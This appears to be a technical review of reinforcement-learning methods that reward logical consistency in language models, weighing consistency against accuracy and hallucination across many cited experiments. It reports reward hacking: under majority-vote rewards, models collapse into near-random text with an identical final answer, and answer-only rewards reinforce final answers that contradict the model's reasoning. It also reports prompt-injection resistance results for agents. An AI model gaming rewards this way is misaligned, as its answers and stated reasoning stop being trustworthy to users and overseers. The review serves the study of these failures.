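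CorrGRPO uses the same denominator for every rollout in a group, so the group's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a positive number, and its update keeps the same direction. A consistency reward with a standard deviation of 0.4 would still far outweigh an accuracy reward with a standard deviation of 0.05 in determining which rollouts are reinforced. CorrGRPO can, however, change how much each question counts relative to other questions and to the KL penalty.

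The table applies the formulas to the two-rollout examples. In the last column, the first rollout scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.2 for consistency, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.8.

| Method | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 | Opposed rewards, totals 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| GRPO without the division | −0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| MO-GRPO, and GDPO before its batch step | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 | 0, 0 |
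| CorrGRPO | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | about −100, 100 |

The last figure is so large because the two rewards have a correlation of −1. The correlations therefore add up to zero, and only a small constant in the code (0.000001, added under the square root) prevents division by zero. Perfect opposition between rewards of unequal scale should be rare in larger groups with many rewards, but the formula offers little protection against it. MO-GRPO and GDPO produce no training signal from the same pair.

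Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with seven rewards for code quality. With CorrGRPO, the largest model solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems on the first attempt, compared with 15.8% with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 14.9% before training. CorrGRPO had the best average over four programming benchmarks at every model size, but not the best score on every measure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 13.1% with GRPO and 10.9% before training, and the share of its programs that ran faster than the reference solution fell from 58.9% before training to 46.7%. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO lowered GDPO's average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

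On tool calling, CorrGRPO got more calls exactly right than GRPO for all three models tested, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. The test set has only 80 examples, so those gaps are about one to three calls. CorrGRPO also had the higher average on API-Bank, a separate benchmark, by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The third set of experiments is the closest to a real conflict between objectives. An agent earned one reward for completing a user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. These rewards can conflict because an agent that does nothing is safe but completes no tasks. For Qwen2.5-3B, CorrGRPO raised the completion rate under attack from GRPO's 66.9% to 84.4%, while successful attacks rose from 0% to 1.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, completion under attack rose from 80.0% to 83.1% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 1.3%. A combined score improved for both models but fell slightly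 for Qwen3-8B, from 80.3% to 79.6%.

### Rewards for logical consistency

None of the three papers tested a reward for logical consistency. A grader can check their second objectives, such as readability, length, format and security, in a single response. It is still unknown whether separate normalisation would preserve accuracy when the other reward compares several answers.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used plain GRPO with a combined reward to train Gemma-4-31B to judge whether a conversation breaks any of 57 rules. Before training, the model often found a violation when it saw one rule alone but found none when it saw all 57 together. The main reward was the estimated probability that the verdict on the full set agreed with the untrained model's verdicts on the separate rules. Two further rewards covered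 the format of the output. One of them was given when the verdict matched the rule-by-rule judgments in the same response.

A model could have earned these rewards by changing its judgments of single rules to fit its overall verdict. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues used a modified KL penalty. On held-out conversations, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its judgments of single rules, so the improvement came mostly from changes to the overall verdicts, as intended. But the training included no accuracy reward, and there was no answer key to check the verdicts against, so the experiment can't show whether the new verdicts were more often right.

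## Why rewarding agreement can increase false statements

Suppose a statement X is true, and a model answers yes to "Is X true?" with probability 0.4 and yes to "Is X false?" with probability 0.5. The two answers are independent. Training then eliminates contradictory pairs of answers and keeps the remaining pairs in their original proportions.

| "Is X true?" | "Is X false?" | Result | Probability before | Probability after |
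|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | both right | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| no | yes | both wrong | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| yes | yes | contradiction | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0 |
| no | no | contradiction | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 |

Consistency rises from 0.5 to 1, but the chance of two wrong answers rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. If the model had said yes to "Is X true?" with probability 0.6, the same training would have raised its accuracy from 55% to 60%. The chance of two wrong answers would still have doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4, but the chance of two right answers would have risen more, from 0.3 to 0.6.

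In general, let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of answering the two questions correctly. Consistency before training is $C = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, and the change in average accuracy is

$$\frac{ab}{C} - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{(a+b-1)(1-C)}{2C}.$$

Accuracy therefore rises if the model's average accuracy on the two questions was above 50%, and falls if it was below. The covariance condition from the previous section gives the same answer, since the covariance of accuracy with consistency is −0.025 in the first case and +0.025 in the second. A model can be above 50% overall and still be below 50% on many facts, and this kind of training would make it worse on those facts while its average improved.

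A model can only drop contradictory pairs in this way if it gives both answers in the same response. If it answers the questions in separate conversations, it can't adjust the second answer to fit the first, so it can become fully consistent only by becoming certain of each answer. Suppose each round of training samples new pairs and teaches the model to give each answer as often as it appears among the compatible ones. Starting from the first example, accuracy on each question would be 0.40 after one round, then 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. In the second example, it would rise to 0.96 over the same four rounds. Two models that began slightly apart would end up giving opposite answers, each about 93% consistent. The same process could strengthen other tendencies, such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

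### Direct measurements

To test this directly, researchers would have to reward logical consistency with reinforcement learning and measure hallucination before and after in several models. Very few studies have done anything similar, and none appears to have found that the same consistency reward increased hallucination in some models and reduced it in others.

The clearest sign of a trade-off comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LCR-RAG*. Their system looks up documents, drafts an answer, checks the draft, and then rewrites the search query and tries again if necessary. Each rewrite earns the reward

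$$R = w_l\,\Delta S_{\text{logic}} + w_f\,\Delta S_{\text{fact}} - c,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change in a score and $c$ is a small cost per rewrite. The factual score is the average probability, as estimated by a separate model, that the best-matching sentence in the documents supports each claim. It therefore measures hallucination against a source. The logic score starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for a contradiction, 0.3 for a gap in the chain of inference, and 0.2 each for circular reasoning and for mismatched entities. A program finds these defects by translating the claims into simple triples (subject, relation, object) and applying about 150 rules.

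Zheng and colleagues varied the ratio of the logic weight to the factual weight from 4:1 to 1:4. When the logic weight dominated, the logic score rose and the factual score dropped sharply, and the reverse happened when the factual weight dominated. Answers matched the reference answers best at ratios between 2:1 and 1:2.

This result is limited because the reinforcement learning did not change the model that wrote the answers. It only trained a small network to choose among three ways of rewriting the query or to stop. The experiment shows that a search for coherent answers can find less well-supported ones, but it does not show that a language model learned to hallucinate. The logic score also partly reflects agreement with a knowledge base. In one example, the checker reported a contradiction because a draft named Martin Scorsese as the director of *Minority Report* and the knowledge base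 named Steven Spielberg. The paper reports the weight comparison only as curves, with no breakdown by model.

Both objectives improved with the system's usual weights, 0.4 for logic and 0.6 for facts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the documents supported 94.5% of the system's claims, compared with 86.2% for an ordinary retrieval system. With each of five answering models, the system's answers were better supported than those of six competing systems on all three benchmarks, and its lead over the best competitor on HotpotQA ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 points. The retrieved documents tied the reward to the truth, and at these weights the effect showed no sign of depending on the model.

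### Agreement among reasoning steps

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the answering models and reported each model's scores on hallucination benchmarks. They studied facts that a model gets wrong in the middle of a long argument but right when asked separately. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on about a third of 2,500 reasoning problems, and a stronger model classified about two thirds of these failures as caused by such errors. A model that can usually recall the fact will probably state it correctly in its other rollouts, so disagreement between rollouts can reveal the error.

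Their method, SSC-GRPO, scores each reasoning step by comparing it with the other rollouts for the same question. The model in training judges whether another rollout supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The step's score is a weighted sum of these judgments, with a weight of 0.8 for rollouts that reached the correct final answer and 0.2 for the rest. The method then multiplies the rollout's advantage $A$ by a factor for each step:

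$$w = \operatorname{clip}\big(1 + \operatorname{sgn}(A)\,\lambda z,\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big).$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the step's score is above the average for its rollout, and $\lambda = 0.05$ keeps the adjustment small.

Correctness labels tie agreement to the truth in two ways. First, correct rollouts get more weight, although a large majority of wrong rollouts can still outvote them. With eight rollouts, a false step that agrees with six wrong rollouts and contradicts one correct rollout scores $6 \times 0.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. Second, the limit on $w$ keeps it positive, so the correctness reward always decides whether a rollout becomes more or less likely, and agreement only changes how strongly each step counts.

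| Model | Training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | none | 48.0% | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| | GRPO | 51.1% | 19.6% | 9.7% |
| | SSC-GRPO | 52.4% | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 65.0% | 45.9% | 16.4% |
| | GRPO | 69.8% | 54.5% | 17.8% |
| | SSC-GRPO | 71.1% | 55.3% | 19.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | none | 65.3% | 35.5% | 15.7% |
| | GRPO | 69.8% | 40.3% | 23.8% |
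| | SSC-GRPO | 71.4% | 42.8% | 24.3% |

SSC-GRPO was more accurate than plain GRPO on all three benchmarks for all three models, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It was less accurate only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.1 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Hu and colleagues also varied the strength of the consistency adjustment when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, and the results show how much the limits matter.

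| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.7% | 78.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO, no consistency adjustment | 89.8% | 84.8% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| λ = 0.05, clipped | 90.6% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| λ = 0.2, clipped | 88.9% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| no scaling or clipping | 85.1% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

A small adjustment helped or made no difference. A larger one did worse than plain GRPO on three of the four tests and no better on the fourth. Without the scaling and clipping, training collapsed, and the model did no better on any test than before training. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that $w$ can become negative without these limits, so training can reinforce the most widely shared steps of a wrong answer and suppress the unusual steps of a right one. The tests measure accuracy in mathematics rather than hallucination, and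 each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point difference there is one problem.

Two other experiments added a reward for agreement to GRPO, though neither reported a hallucination rate. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) is about models that change their choice when the options change order. Adding the agreement reward raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency on MT-Bench from 80.6% to 83.1% without reducing its accuracy. The full method, which also changed how GRPO computes advantages, slightly reduced accuracy on some benchmarks.

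In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the reward was 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus for agreeing with other answers to the same problem more often than chance. The bonus made no detectable difference. Repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the model's consistency score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the effect of the bonus was within that range. According to the paper, a bonus matters only if it changes the direction of the advantages, because making them larger has little effect when training caps the size of each step. When a correctness reward already rewards the same answers, adding an agreement bonus may change little.

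### Agreement with evidence

Instead of rewarding agreement among a model's own statements, developers can reward agreement with evidence. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. A separate model compared the written reasoning with each section of the record and subtracted the probability of a contradiction from the probability of support. The section with the largest result, positive or negative, set the evidence score $r_g$, which runs from −1 to 1. The full reward was

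$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2 \cdot \frac{r_g + 1}{2}.$$

Excluding the point for format, a wrong diagnosis with perfect support earned 2 points, while a correct diagnosis that the record flatly contradicted earned 1. The reward was thus tied to the truth mainly through the evidence, and less through the reference diagnoses.

The evidence usually supported the right diagnosis, so accuracy improved too. For Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score of the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Its hallucination rate fell from 11.6% to nearly a fifth of that. On the bar exam questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had strong support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

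Tamo and colleagues define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong diagnosis that the record clearly contradicts. They put wrong diagnoses with strong or weak support in another category. The reward and the hallucination rate rely on the same evidence score, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to raise that score. The rise in diagnostic accuracy is more convincing because a different model judged it.

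The researchers also sampled several responses from each untrained model, grouped similar diagnoses and took a majority vote. This comparison comes closer to isolating agreement among answers, although it involves no reinforcement learning.

| Model | F1, single response | F1, majority vote | Hallucinations, single response | Hallucinations, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 39.3 | 11.6% | 10.7% |
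| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 34.8 | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.3 | 46.8 | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 41.9 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 41.0 | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 | 48.6 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 46.0 | 44.0 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 43.6 | 41.2 | 14.4% | 15.2% |

Voting, which selects for agreement, lowered the hallucination rate for three models and raised it for five. It lowered diagnostic accuracy for seven of the eight, even though the average evidence score rose for all of them. This is weaker evidence than a training experiment would provide, because the models themselves did not change. Six of the eight differences in hallucination rate were also smaller than one point.

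### Majority votes as a reward

Some developers use the majority vote as a training reward because it requires no labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. This rewards agreement among repeated answers to one question rather than logical consistency across different questions, but it can entrench errors in the same way.

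A model might give the right answer to one question with probability 0.4 and no wrong answer with probability above 0.2. On a second question, it might give the right answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.5. Training on majority votes pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1 on the first question and towards 0 on the second. Average accuracy rises from 0.35 to 0.5, but the model no longer answers the second question correctly. If training on one question did not affect answers to others, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was initially right. In practice it does affect them, so final accuracy can be higher or much lower than that.

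When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement on two of their three sets of mathematics problems, its peak accuracy on separate test problems matched that of training with true labels. When they trained on the third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went on for longer.

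As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original output distribution. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because all the rollouts agree. The researchers suggest stopping training early, when accuracy on a small set of labelled problems peaks. The labels don't affect the reward, but they make the stopping point depend on whether the answers are correct.

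*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B was answering "0" to unrelated science questions. For a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated in its reasoning that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar. For another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its reasoning contained the correct formula. In both cases, the model then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward for matching the majority vote. Rewarding agreement between rollouts had made the model's final answers inconsistent with its reasoning.

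Agreement can increase without improving accuracy even if the model does not collapse completely. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer while Qwen2.5-7B trained on problems from AIME 2024. This share rose much faster when the model was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on true labels, but the extra agreement did not make the model more accurate.

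Newer methods try to catch the problem earlier. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the votes, and another that also compares answers to related questions and uses a second, slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A frozen reference, such as the untrained model's verdicts that Liao and colleagues used, can't drift during training, but it keeps any mistakes the original model made.

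### Using the reasoning instead of the vote

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, looked for a better signal in the reasoning that leads to an answer. Their method, CoVo, collects the different final answers a model gives to a question. After each reasoning step in a rollout, it checks which of those answers the model rates most likely. The rollout's consistency, $\mathrm{Con}$, is the share of steps at which its own final answer is rated most likely. Its volatility, $\mathrm{Vol}$, is how far into the reasoning a different answer was last rated most likely, as a fraction of the total number of steps. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, rollouts with correct answers tended to settle on their final answer earlier than those with wrong answers.

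All $G$ rollouts that share a final answer receive the same reward,

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert,$$

plus a bonus for less predictable reasoning. Because the formula divides by $G$, an answer earns nothing extra for being common, and a minority answer can win if the reasoning behind it is steadier. The penalty for volatility is weaker than it looks. If all the rollouts that share an answer are equally volatile, the vectors point in the same direction and the reward is simply their average consistency.

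CoVo did about as well as GRPO with labels on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. CoVo raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 47.0% to 51.2%, while GRPO raised it to 51.8%. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CoVo raised accuracy from 63.6% to 68.2%, while GRPO raised it to 67.4%. But a majority-vote reward reached 51.0% and 67.8% on the same models, so CoVo solved only one or two more problems than voting did.

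Zhang and colleagues did not measure hallucination. CoVo uses neither labels nor documents, so it can favor true answers only through what the model has already learned. That may be enough when wrong answers come from uncertain reasoning. It protects less against a false claim to which the model assigns high probability, because the reasoning may reach the wrong answer early and not change.

### Logical rules with and without facts

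Supervised training is a useful comparison because researchers can add known facts and logical rules separately. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) extended their earlier work on the daffodil rule to larger models and more kinds of rule. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on simple statements such as "an albatross is a bird" and tested it on facts that the rule-based training had not covered.

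| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Negation consistency | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| implication rules with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| all of these rules with known facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A model that is wrong about both a statement and its negation still satisfies the negation rule, so training on this rule alone is the closest real case to the example of X. Negation consistency rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while factual accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes the change in accuracy as a 19% improvement, but its table shows a fall of about that size.

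Training on implication rules with known facts had the opposite effect. Factual accuracy reached 0.98 on the original statements, but the model contradicted itself on 99% of the pairs that tested negation. It must therefore have been wrong about nearly every negated statement, but the accuracy score did not include those.

Combining the rules with the known facts improved all three measures compared with the untrained model, so there was no trade-off by the definition used earlier. Factual accuracy was lower than with implication rules alone (0.75 compared with 0.98), but the combined model was probably right more often if negated statements are also counted. The combined training also improved Llama 3.1 8B on every measure, raising its factual accuracy from 0.45 to 0.73 and its negation consistency from 0.42 to 0.80.

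Only some of the gains carried over to other material. Calanzone and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 7B on six general categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42. But the model's score for applying rules in reverse, such as concluding that something is not a dog because it is not an animal, fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

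The known facts in these experiments serve the same purpose as labels in reinforcement learning, and they have to be correct. The researchers warn that training on incorrect or conflicting rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent, and that someone could use false rules to steer a model towards the conclusions they want.

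## How rewarding only the final answer affects the consistency of reasoning

Training can also create contradictions within a single response, even when every label is correct. Developers often reward only the final answer, because a program can compare an answer with a key but can't easily check an argument. The model then gets the same reward even if its written reasoning reaches a different conclusion from its final answer.

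### How a contradictory response earns full reward

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and B is correct. GRPO samples four rollouts.

| Conclusion of the reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1 | +1 |
| C | B | 1 | +1 |
| B | D | 0 | −1 |
| C | C | 0 | −1 |

When only the final answer is rewarded and B is correct, training reinforces a rollout that argues for C but answers B just as strongly as one that argues for B and answers B. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the optimizer doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a rigorous proof. Because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, it reinforces the mistaken argument for C along with the correct answer. It also makes a sound argument for B less likely if the rollout ends with D.

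Faulty reasoning that doesn't contradict the answer can also earn full reward. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts what a program will return and makes errors that happen to cancel out. Another shortcut to more reward is to fit more attempts into one response. In *Agon* (2026), GRPO training lengthened the average response from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens while accuracy rose by 7 points.

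Equal rewards do not by themselves make contradictions more common. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts whose answer follows their reasoning, $s$ the share of those that are correct, and $h$ the share of the remaining rollouts that are correct. By the covariance rule for reward components, rewarding correctness initially changes consistency at the rate

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{consistent}, \text{correct}) = c(1-c)(s-h).$$

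Consistency falls only if $h$ is greater than $s$, that is, if the model is right more often when it departs from its reasoning than when it follows it. Suppose the reasoning picks the right option 40% of the time, and in 10% of rollouts the model ignores it and picks one of the other three options at random. Then $s = 0.4$ and $h = 0.6/3 = 0.2$, so the rate is +0.018 and training makes the model more consistent. Random guesses like these would lower consistency only if the reasoning were right less than a quarter of the time.

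Shortcuts are a bigger problem than luck. If the model can often recognise the right option from a visual cue or the wording of the options, $h$ might be 0.5, in which case the rate is −0.009 and consistency falls. The formula leaves out the effects of shared parameters, which could raise or lower consistency.

### Evidence from models that take images and video

Most of the experiments used vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, started from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned from examples to write out its reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions about images and videos.

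Two tests measured consistency. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the final answer agreed with the reasoning. The second kept the reasoning, shuffled the answer options, and checked whether the model still chose the same answer.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | accuracy | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| | consistent according to the judge | 85.2% | 81.3% |
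| MMVU (expert-level video questions) | accuracy | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| | consistent according to the judge | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| | same choice after shuffling | 31.4% | 49.8% |

Only MathVista shows the expected trade-off, because accuracy on MMVU also fell slightly. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found a decline, from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU, but these are differences of only three and two responses.

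Scores on the shuffling test moved in the opposite direction, as they did on two other video benchmarks. Huang and colleagues attribute the low initial scores to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, that letter labels a different option. A model that copies the letter will pass the judge's test but fail the shuffling test, so the two tests can give opposite results on whether training helped.

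Lucky answers were also less common than the opposite error when Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, another video model trained with GRPO, on MMVU. The model gave a wrong answer after correct reasoning in 18.4% of cases and a right answer after flawed reasoning in only 2.5%. They suggest that penalizing responses with correct reasoning but a wrong answer suppresses good reasoning, as in the rollout above that argued for B and answered D.

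*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) reports lower consistency on questions about first-person videos, where the model had to choose the next action in a task. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on videos like those in training, and from 31.3% to 46.7% on unfamiliar tasks and settings. However, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of the trained model's responses, which is a stricter test than looking for a contradiction. In one response that failed this test, the reasoning suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but the answer was to hit it with the club. The paper concludes that GRPO often reduces consistency, but it gives no figure for the model before training, so the experiment doesn't show that consistency fell.

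In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, adding 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. At intervals during training, they tested the model on five benchmarks and used Qwen3-32B to judge whether its reasoning agreed with its answers. Accuracy rose, but consistency generally declined. They plot these results without giving before-and-after percentages, and they warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets.

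The judge seems reliable enough to support the general trend. On 600 responses from two published models, its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human annotators 91.8% of the time. It was somewhat stricter, marking 65.3% of responses consistent compared with the annotators' 70.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also started some models' reasoning with a false statement. In one example, the supplied text placed some yellow apples at the top of the image. The model continued the argument and concluded that they were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right". The models that best kept their accuracy after a false start were also the least consistent. A contradiction is therefore sometimes a sign that the model kept the error out of its answer, although correcting it in the reasoning would be better still. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models were much more consistent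 on the same benchmarks, so inconsistency on these tasks is avoidable.

Two other groups report the same problem. *CORA* (2026) found that contradictions persisted after reinforcement learning on images. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether a computer-using agent's next action was correct. During GRPO, the model sometimes gave reasons for an action and then rejected it.

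### Text-only evidence from law and medicine

The clearest measurements come from a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained in *CLARITY* on multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal exams and US medical licensing exams. With GRPO and answer-only rewards, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5% in law and from 49.4% to 63.6% in medicine. Consistency, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell from 92.3% to 69.3% in law and from 88.7% to 81.3% in medicine. Combining these figures with the reported share of responses that were both correct and consistent shows how consistency differed between correct and incorrect answers.

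| Response | Law, before | Law, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, consistent | 28.5% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| correct, inconsistent | 0.8% | 13.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| wrong, consistent | 63.8% | 24.3% | 46.2% | 23.5% |
| wrong, inconsistent | 6.9% | 17.3% | 4.4% | 12.9% |

In law, more than two fifths of the gain in accuracy came from correct answers that contradicted their reasoning. In medicine, such answers became slightly less common, and the whole increase in inconsistency was among wrong answers. GRPO penalizes wrong answers, so it did not directly reinforce these inconsistent responses. More likely, training weakened the connection between reasoning and answer in general.

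In law, the trained model's inconsistent answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 65% for its consistent answers. Even 44% is well above blind guessing, because a question could have several correct options and only the exact set earned a reward, which with four options means picking one of 15 possible non-empty sets. By the covariance formula, the difference between the two rates would favor consistency, but the rates pool easy and hard questions, while GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question.

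Lin and colleagues found that most of the increase came from two kinds of contradiction. In one, the model accepted several options in its reasoning but included only some of them in its answer. In the other, it reached one option in its reasoning but gave a different one as its answer. The exact rates are uncertain because DeepSeek-V3's judgments correlated only moderately with a human reader's (0.61).

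### Adding consistency to the reward

Each remedy changes the reward for at least one of the four kinds of response. The table leaves out rewards for format and length. For ACRE, Huang and colleagues' method, "consistent" means the model makes the same choice after the options are shuffled.

| Reward | Correct, consistent | Correct, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
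| answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ACRE | 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 or 0 |
| GRPO-CARE | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CLARITY, second stage | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

ACRE applies the shuffling test during training. After each rollout, the model answers again with the same reasoning and reordered options. The consistency reward, which is added to the reward for the original answer, is

$$r_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both answers are correct,} \\ 0.9 & \text{if exactly one is correct,} \\ 0.3 & \text{if both give the same wrong option,} \\ 0 & \text{if they give different wrong options.} \end{cases}$$

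ACRE hardly discourages lucky answers, because a correct answer that changes after shuffling loses only 0.1 in reward. It has a much larger effect when the first answer is wrong and the second is right. The reasoning in such a rollout may have been sound, and it now receives a reward of 0.9, three times as much as a rollout that repeats the same mistake.

On MMVU, ACRE reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for GRPO, and the consistency rate measured by the judge rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.5% and consistency from 81.3% to 87.5%. The share of MMVU answers that stayed the same after the options were shuffled rose from 49.8% to 74.6%, although ACRE trains directly for this test. In a separate comparison, training with ACRE took 5.6 GPU hours instead of 4.5.

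Huang and colleagues also varied the coefficients. Raising the 0.9 to 1 lowered MMVU accuracy to 64.5%, and reducing it to 0.8 or 0.7 gave about 63.7%. Accuracy was 64.3% with no reward for repeating a wrong answer and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. A small reward for repeating a wrong answer therefore seems to have helped, while a larger one lowered accuracy. These differences are small, and because the coefficients were compared on MMVU itself, some of ACRE's advantage there may come from tuning.

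GRPO-CARE pays a consistency bonus only to correct rollouts. A reference model, which is a slowly changing copy of the model in training, reads the question and the rollout's reasoning. The method then computes $p$, the average probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the rollout's answer, and caps it at 0.95. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{acc}}\, \mathbb{1}\big[p \ge \operatorname{mean}(p) - 0.01\big],$$

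where the mean covers only the correct rollouts in the group. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) explains why some link to correctness is necessary: after a line of reasoning, the probability of the model's own answer mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning, so a confident wrong answer would also score well. Its own method scores the probability of the reference answer instead.

Because the bonus depends on the group average, at least one correct rollout always receives it, even if none contains good reasoning. If all the rollouts are wrong, none receives the bonus, so it can't reinforce a shared mistake the way majority voting can.

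Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, arguing that it restricts long reasoning more than short answers. Their ablations show how much removing it contributed.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar videos | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| bonus proportional to $p$ | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
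| reference model answers again from the reasoning | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

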